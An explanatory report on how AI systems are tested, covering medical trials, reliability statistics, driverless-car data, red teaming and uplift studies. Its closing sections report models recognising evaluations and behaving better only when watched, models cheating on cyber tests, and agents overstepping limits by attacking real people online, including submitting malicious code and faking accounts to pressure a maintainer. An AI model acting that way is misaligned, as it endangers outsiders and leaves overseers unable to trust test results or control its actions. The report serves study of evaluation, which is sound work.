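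The trial's two-week follow-up was also short. A clinician called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool's warning, and who may now need surgery. If the child's condition would have taken months to cause harm, a two-week follow-up could not have detected the benefit of that warning. But a single story can't show how often the tool helps or misleads. The trial is better evidence, and Penda has no good evidence from it yet that patients recover better with the tool.

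*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found that 70 of 86 trials, or 81%, had positive main results. Some of that success may reflect which trials get published and how easy their chosen outcomes were to improve.

### Mammograms from 106,000 women

The strongest evidence for a medical AI system comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

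Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was interval cancer, which means a cancer that screening misses and that someone diagnoses within two years or before the next screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers behind these rates:

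| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer attributes the 12% reduction to AI, but the trial does not establish that. The researchers would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction.

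The trial did establish "non-inferiority". Its protocol allowed the interval-cancer rate to be at most 20% higher with AI than without it, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 18%. The trial passed narrowly, but the result is still valuable because an earlier analysis had found that AI reduced the number of screen readings by 44%. A country short of radiologists could reasonably adopt a system that does about as well with far less of their time.

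The totals in the table make the gain in sensitivity harder to interpret. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Without AI, most of these would probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Researchers will need results from later screening rounds to tell.

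The results may not hold everywhere, because the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and radiologists who were at least moderately experienced. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), adds that without data on race or ethnicity, no one can check how the AI performs in diverse populations.

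### Field tests for general-purpose systems

A general-purpose model has no single setting to visit, so NIST tried a substitute in a pilot called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. Each task stood in for a more serious one. Spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

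NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail, and with ordinary users. The tests with ordinary users, which NIST calls field testing, put people in realistic situations and let them chat as long as they liked. Someone planning a meal could mention their own dietary restrictions, whereas the fixed prompts all asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

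Annotators then scored the conversations. For three of the applications, the table shows the average score on the five questions about risk and usefulness that NIST used for both fixed prompts and field tests. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| TV guide | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 2.8 |

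The fixed prompts made the trip planner look safer than it was with ordinary users, and the meal planner look much riskier. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding the same amount to every score. Because the pilot covered so few applications and prompts, it is better evidence that the methods can disagree than of how much they disagree. The annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules.

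The field test also measured intentions rather than real use. NIST asked users how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, and people often don't do what they say they will.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both worked on ARIA's design, propose testing on a larger scale. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would run a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people use commercial AI systems remotely to complete realistic tasks. The sandbox would log whether they used the AI's answer, overrode it or went back to their old way of working, and participants would describe what happened in their own words. Automated scripts would run the same tasks so evaluators could measure the difference between scripted and human use.

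Organisations would share the cost, which helps because few could recruit thousands of people themselves. To protect participants, the sandbox replaces dangerous situations with harmless proxy tasks. This is ethically right, but it weakens the evidence for high-stakes uses. A person who double-checks a chatbot's travel advice may not double-check its medical advice when they have chest pain. FRAME would need to compare some proxy tasks with real cases to find out how well they predict behaviour.

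### Slow trials, newer models and the people at risk

Developers object that trials take too long, but some can be much faster than others. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its full results in January 2026. Two years of that wait were unavoidable because interval cancers take time to appear. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the Kenyan trial in March, and the last patient's 14 days ended in July. The results came out in June 2026, but a clinic network that runs its own trial can act on its findings without waiting for a journal to publish them.

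The model may also be out of date by the time a trial ends. OpenAI had far stronger models than GPT-4o by June 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The trial's results strictly apply only to that version.

Some lessons from a trial still apply when a better model replaces the one tested. Advice that comes after the patient has left for the pharmacy will be awkward, however good it is. Findings about patients' health are less likely to carry over, since a stronger model might well succeed where GPT-4o did not. But a stronger model can also change how people behave, because staff who see very few wrong alerts may stop checking them.

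A hospital can repeat the inexpensive tests for every new model by running it on past records, and then for a few weeks without showing staff its output. It needs another trial mainly when the new version changes what staff do. A large network could also give each new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinics first, which would make testing part of its normal software updates.

A more serious objection is that people in a pilot bear the consequences of a system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Releasing the system without a pilot would expose more people to the same risk, and nobody would count the injuries, but that doesn't entitle a hospital to experiment on whoever arrives. It should first do all the testing it can without exposing patients. The kidney model in Toronto failed completely at this stage and harmed no one. During the pilot, someone should check the outputs and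 have the authority to stop it. The physicians in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues went further and treated every patient themselves.

Medical research normally requires informed consent, though ethics committees can waive it for some low-risk studies. Consent is difficult when a trial randomizes clinicians, because a patient who dislikes the tool may have no other clinician to see that day. Kenya's health ministry, the county and an ethics committee, among others, approved Penda's earlier study. Such approval is an important check, but it doesn't mean the patients themselves have agreed to take part. A sedated patient can't consent at all, and benefits claimants, like those whose applications Amsterdam scored in its welfare pilot, can hardly refuse to deal with the office that pays their rent.

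Even a silent trial can create a dilemma. Suppose the hidden sepsis alarm flags a patient whom the doctors think is fine, and a researcher sees the score. The patient could die if the researcher says nothing, but warning the doctors would spoil the comparison for that patient. The hospital should decide before the trial who may look at the scores and when they must intervene. Researchers can avoid the dilemma by looking only after patients have gone home, but then they can't use the scores to help those patients.

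A small pilot puts fewer people at risk, but it is also more likely to miss rare harms. If an alarm seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 200 patients has about an 82% chance of ending without any such case.

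## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

When a pilot with 200 patients produces no serious harm, testers can calculate how high the rate of serious harm could still plausibly be. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent of one another and resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

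(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the pilot, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, so the alarm could be seriously harming as many as one patient in 67.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about chest pain less than once in 10,000 replies. That takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one reply fails, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the developer needs about 47,400 trials. With two failures, it needs about 63,000.

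Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 dangerous replies a day if people use the chatbot a million times a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take three million trials without a dangerous reply. A doctor who judged one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years, to check them all.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same cars 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. There were 77 reported injuries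 per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher by driving about 4 million miles without one.

One company has now driven almost the first distance. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where the cars drive most. These approximate counts follow from the reductions it publishes:

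| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The mileage is clearly enough for injuries and airbags. It is also enough for the last row, despite only three crashes, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for a count of three is nearly nine, about 85% below 58.

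A total of 271 million miles is not enough to judge deaths alone. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

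Others have checked the less severe outcomes. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

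All of these studies are about one company, Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that crash-rate studies can cover only operators that publish their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo did.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A New York report claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that claim wrong. Any such comparison depends on very few serious crashes, so it is weak evidence either way.

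The journalist David Zipper (2026) argues the sceptical case in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that his examples of strange mistakes, such as driving into floodwater, mean little without a comparison of how often robotaxis and human drivers do dangerous things. The Argument is right about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. We still don't know whether Waymos have a lower death rate than human drivers, though a 95% fall in serious crashes makes a higher one unlikely.

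The figures leave out freeways and snowy cities, and they pool many versions of the software. The evidence also arrived after release. A developer has to decide whether to put a new version on the road when that version has driven none of those miles.

### When 30,000 prompts are worth 5,450

A team that needs 30,000 test prompts for its chatbot may write 3,000 templates and make ten versions of each by changing the patient's age or the time of day. A chatbot that handles one version well will probably handle the other nine, so those nine add less evidence than nine new templates would.

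The within-template correlation measures how alike the results are. It is 0 if versions of one template are no more alike than prompts from different templates, and 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. To find how many independent prompts the set is worth, statisticians divide its size by the "design effect". For ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, this is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 30,000 prompts are therefore worth about 5,450 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/5,450, or about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 550 dangerous replies daily. Writing more versions of the same 3,000 templates would hardly help, because at this correlation even unlimited versions would be worth only 6,000 independent prompts. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 16,500 templates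 with ten versions each, or 30,000 prompts that share no templates.

The formula is only approximate for very rare failures, and the correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The team could use the correlation from an earlier version of the chatbot that failed more often. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count templates instead of prompts, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000.

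### Testing until it passes

The rule of three applies only to prompts that had no influence on the system. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10 of 30,000 independent prompts, so its failure rate is probably about 1 in 3,000. The developer corrects those ten replies, runs the same prompts again and gets no failures. Applying the rule to the second run would give a rate below 1 in 10,000, but if the correction works only for those ten prompts, the rate in use has barely changed.

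A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. On that view, the count of failure-free running time starts again after every substantial change.

Fresh prompts solve the first problem but not the problem of repeated attempts. A chatbot that fails on average once in 10,000 replies has a 5% chance of answering 30,000 fresh prompts without a failure. If its developer can try again with a new set after each failed test, the chatbot is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts.

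Even one extension raises the chance of a lucky pass. A tester who plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,400 if one fails would pass this chatbot about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A developer who wants five attempts can require about 46,000 clean trials in each, set beforehand, to keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5%. The simplest safeguard is to keep one set of prompts sealed and use it once.

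### Simulation and hard cases

When developers cannot prove a property for all inputs, they can reduce the number of trials they need in other ways, but each relies on an extra assumption.

Simulation replaces real trials with artificial ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides evidence about deaths that road mileage could not. The evidence depends on simulated cars and people behaving like real ones. The sample also contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't show how often the software would cause a crash that a human would not.

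Testers can also sample hard cases deliberately. Suppose one message in 1,000 to the chatbot describes a heart attack without mentioning the chest. Testers write 3,000 such messages, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice on 30 of them, or 1%. Failures of this kind then occur in one in 100,000 of all replies (1% of 1/1,000). Testers would need about three million ordinary messages to find 30 of them.

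This works only if testers know how common the hard cases are. If they assume one message in 1,000 is hard and the true figure is one in 100, failures are ten times as common as they estimated. Testers must also sample the easy cases, which may contain failures they did not think to look for. It is even harder to judge how common a failure is when people find it by attacking the system, because a failure found after a long search may be one that ordinary users would never meet.

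*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output from small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for that search. The other method fits a curve to the numbers the model computes just before choosing a word, then extrapolates it. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary random sampling. The study required a formal description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the messages frightened patients send.

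### Counting what testers already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence. A simple version treats the earlier evidence as a number of clean trials already run. If a developer counts experience with a previous chatbot as 20,000 clean trials, it needs only 10,000 more to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the new chatbot turns out to be too different for that experience to count, the 10,000 trials support only a bound of 3 in 10,000.

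Littlewood and Strigini showed that the conclusions an observer can draw from testing depend heavily on the observer's starting belief. An observer who starts with no view and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer could expect a million hours after the same test only if they had essentially expected that before the test.

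A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next project. If ten out of ten earlier projects met their reliability target, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its own. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. They give no measured accuracy for such forecasts.

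### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

A language model can give different replies to the same question, so a question that got a safe reply in a test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to predict failures that have not yet happened.

They first estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful output for each test question. They can sometimes calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and otherwise they ask the question many times. They then use the ten riskiest questions to fit a line showing how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

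Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly produce no harmful replies, but the increase in the highest risk between 100 and 1,000 questions would still be a warning sign.

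If p is the probability of the failure on the riskiest of n questions, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maximums, gives reason to expect this for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

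The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

An error of a factor of 50 is too large for a pass mark of 1 in 10,000, but a developer can still use the forecast as a reason to delay a release. The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their questions in response to the model's replies, as a determined attacker would. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions.

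### Can anyone show one failure in a billion?

Aviation engineers have faced a harder version of this problem. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail only once in a billion 10-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The target is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

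Both papers considered ways to avoid the long testing time. One is to fix each bug testers find and predict how reliability will grow. The most common bugs appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program, they found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

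Engineers could also have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could make a very reliable system. Experiments found a smaller gain, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even tests, good methods and a good record combined would not be enough to show that failures are as rare as required.

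Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but that testers can run quickly. With the same target and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time to the first failure depends on how often the system acts:

| Decisions in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |

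They thought this would help few real-time systems, since slower systems usually take longer to run. It seems more promising for software that scores benefit claims, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But somebody must also know the right answer to each test. If an automatic judge detects only half of the failures, 30,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

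Later replies have mostly narrowed the argument. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing falls short for avionics but questions whether the software must be ultra reliable. A software failure causes an accident only if nothing else prevents one, so a less reliable program may be acceptable where a pilot or a simple backup can take over. The developer then needs evidence about the pilot or the backup too.

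Twenty years after submitting their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct. They still held that some requirements were beyond what anyone could show before a system was used.

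Littlewood and Strigini also objected when some engineers used their argument to call for abandoning probabilities for software altogether, and when others took the impossibility of proof as a defence of existing certification. They replied that the only way to find out which practices work is to measure how often systems approved under them later fail, and that the industry had collected little of that evidence. Strigini's workshop slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), still discuss why expensive analyses that predict a very low chance of accidents are so often wrong.

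One alternative in the 2011 paper is to set a less strict requirement for the start of a system's life, and to treat this openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Driverless cars have in effect done this. The evidence on injuries is now strong because it accumulated while the cars shared the road with the public.

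## Red teaming, capability tests and systems that know they are being tested

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer learns about its weaknesses before release. A determined person could cause in an afternoon a failure that the developer might find only after sampling 30,000 ordinary messages at random. With the chatbot that answers questions about chest pain, red teamers might insist that the pain is only heartburn, mention a worrying symptom once and then change the subject, or pose as a doctor who wants to send a patient home.

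*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. The term became widely known in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

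Red teaming is easy to confuse with three other activities:

| Activity | What it would examine in the chest-pain chatbot |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking | How many of 500 fixed questions the chatbot answers correctly |
| Penetration testing | Whether an intruder can break into the servers and read patients' conversations |
| Audit | Whether the developer followed its own rules and kept the records it promised |
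| Red teaming | What harmful replies a resourceful person can get from the chatbot |

These kinds of testing overlap. A red teamer who gets the chatbot to reveal another patient's messages has also done some penetration testing. Once a team has found an attack, the developer can add it to a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks run on every new version. A new version can pass that benchmark even if it resists no other attacks.

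### What a search for failures proves

One reproducible failure disproves the claim that a chatbot never tells someone with heart attack symptoms to stay at home, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary patients get that advice. Frequency matters less for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then tell others how.

A red-teaming search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose five red teamers make 600 attempts each without finding a failure. If those 3,000 attempts were a random sample of real use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but they include only what five people thought to try. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Welsh and nobody on the team writes Welsh, more attempts by the same team would not reveal the problem.

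A developer can measure how well a red team finds faults by planting some in a copy of the system, a method software engineers call fault seeding. If the team finds 15 of 20 planted faults, a clean result on the real system means more than if the team had found only two. The real faults may still be harder to find than the planted ones.

Testing a model only once can miss harmful behaviour. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of expert red teaming. Experts either take a model through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. They usually test each scenario only once because the work takes so much time. A model that gives a harmful answer on one attempt in five would pass a single test 80% of the time.

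### Too narrow and too late

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become a search for flaws in models already built. It tends to neglect the people and software around the model, including insiders who might misuse it. Most testing is in English, and many testers have little training in law, languages or the social setting. The field also has no agreed scope or criteria, so a company can red-team for show.

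Red teamers might fail to make a benefits office's letter-writing tool say anything false about a claimant. If managers then set a quota that leaves clerks no time to read the letters, an ordinary mistake will reach a family that can't recognize it. Testers would not find this risk by attacking the model alone.

Single-message attacks have a similar weakness. Testers can easily automate thousands of them, but a real user can rephrase a request, add a detail or keep pressing until the system complies. In the British chatbot trial, models did worse over several turns than on a single message, even though nobody was attacking them.

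Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the whole system, as well as the model, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the design stage how users might come to rely on the system too much. Teams would include engineers, policy experts and specialists in the field, and could also recruit people from affected groups. The developer would track each problem, fix the important ones and check that the fixes had not caused new ones.

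That last step is the easiest to defend, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. But if asking whether a project needs AI counts as red teaming, a company can say it has red-teamed a product after holding a meeting. The proposal also rests on experience in cybersecurity and includes no comparison of systems tested in the old and new ways. It seems better to put the broad questions in the test plan and keep the term "red teaming" for attempts to cause a failure.

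### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or explaining why a laboratory experiment failed. These tests matter most for general-purpose models, because an ability can be dangerous even if the developer never intended anyone to use it.

A model's score on a capability test is a lower bound on its ability, because a model that fails a problem may have had a poor prompt or lacked a tool that real users would give it. Elicitation is the effort testers put into raising that bound. They can reword the instructions, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, or add software that lets it search the internet and keep files.

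A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. A person who can recognise a correct solution could therefore get far more from the model than its 20% score suggests.

In its early years, UK AISI wrote that it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests drew out close to the most a well-motivated person could get from a model. It planned to start with automated tests lasting a few days and move to weeks of expert work if the results were worrying. If the first tests fail to draw out what a model can do, their results may look reassuring and the expert work may never happen. The institute did not say how often this would occur.

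Some errors make a score too high. A model may have seen the answers in training, or testers may have tuned their prompts on the same tasks they later scored, which is why the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Models also cheat, and in July 2026 UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test, its score isn't a lower bound on the skill the test was meant to measure.

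### Novices with and without a model

Researchers use uplift trials to study whether a model helps an unskilled person do something dangerous, which test scores don't directly measure. These trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the volunteers do harmless tasks that need similar skills.

By early 2025, benchmark scores in biology were alarming. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of how such models affected beginners' work in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled more complicated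 work with viruses. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The main measure in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was whether people completed the whole workflow. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with models, and about five (6.6%) in the group without. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference in completion rates from 9 percentage points lower with models to 6 points higher. If models had doubled the completion rate to 13%, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase.

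*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, points to a positive trend, with the model group more successful in 16 of 17 comparisons. This would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they came from the same 153 people, so a few able participants in one group could have shifted many of the results at once. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

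*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets with the internet, and novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of them.

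The two results are compatible. Hands-on laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong, and a written answer can supply only part of that. A benchmark score or a computer exercise may therefore overstate the danger from a beginner who still has to do the physical work.

In the study Zhang reports, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, as they had in the British medical trial. People were not getting the best from the models, so their results could improve with practice even if the models stayed the same. Much stronger models have been released since the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so its result can't be treated as an upper limit on what a beginner could do with them.

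### "It behaved well in the test"

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test must determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not only whether it can. People who see a good result tend to infer that the model will also behave well in use. That inference is sound only if being tested does not itself change the model's behaviour.

A product can behave differently in a test than in use. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

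Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It distorts a result only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it takes to be real and never in cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If it mistakes 1% of real cases for tests, the rate in real use will be 9.9%.

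Models have become very good at recognising tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to do the same. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain many of its answers.

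Those figures measure what a model can recognise when asked. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. They found these in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the lower figures don't rule out an effect on behaviour.

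In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from a user. The models then took far fewer covert actions, but they also mentioned more often that they were being evaluated. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if the change made them aware of a test and more if it made them unaware. Some of the improvement was therefore probably specific to tests.

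A model can also misjudge its situation in a way that makes misbehaviour look too common. If it reasons as though it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt, it may do things it would avoid with real people. Testers call this simulation awareness. Recognising an alignment test could have the opposite effect and make misbehaviour look too rare.

### The July 2026 incident

In a British test, a model mistook real people for part of the exercise. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute set several models the cybersecurity challenge of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out many steps by themselves. Staff left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full abilities.

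UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this challenge with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

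The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. The institute had no system for watching the runs as they happened, so it learned of the attack only when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic. It has since promised real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

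According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). The figure applies to a very hard task with the filters off, so it can't be used to predict what an ordinary customer would see. But one real attack is enough to prove that the model could do this outside a simulation.

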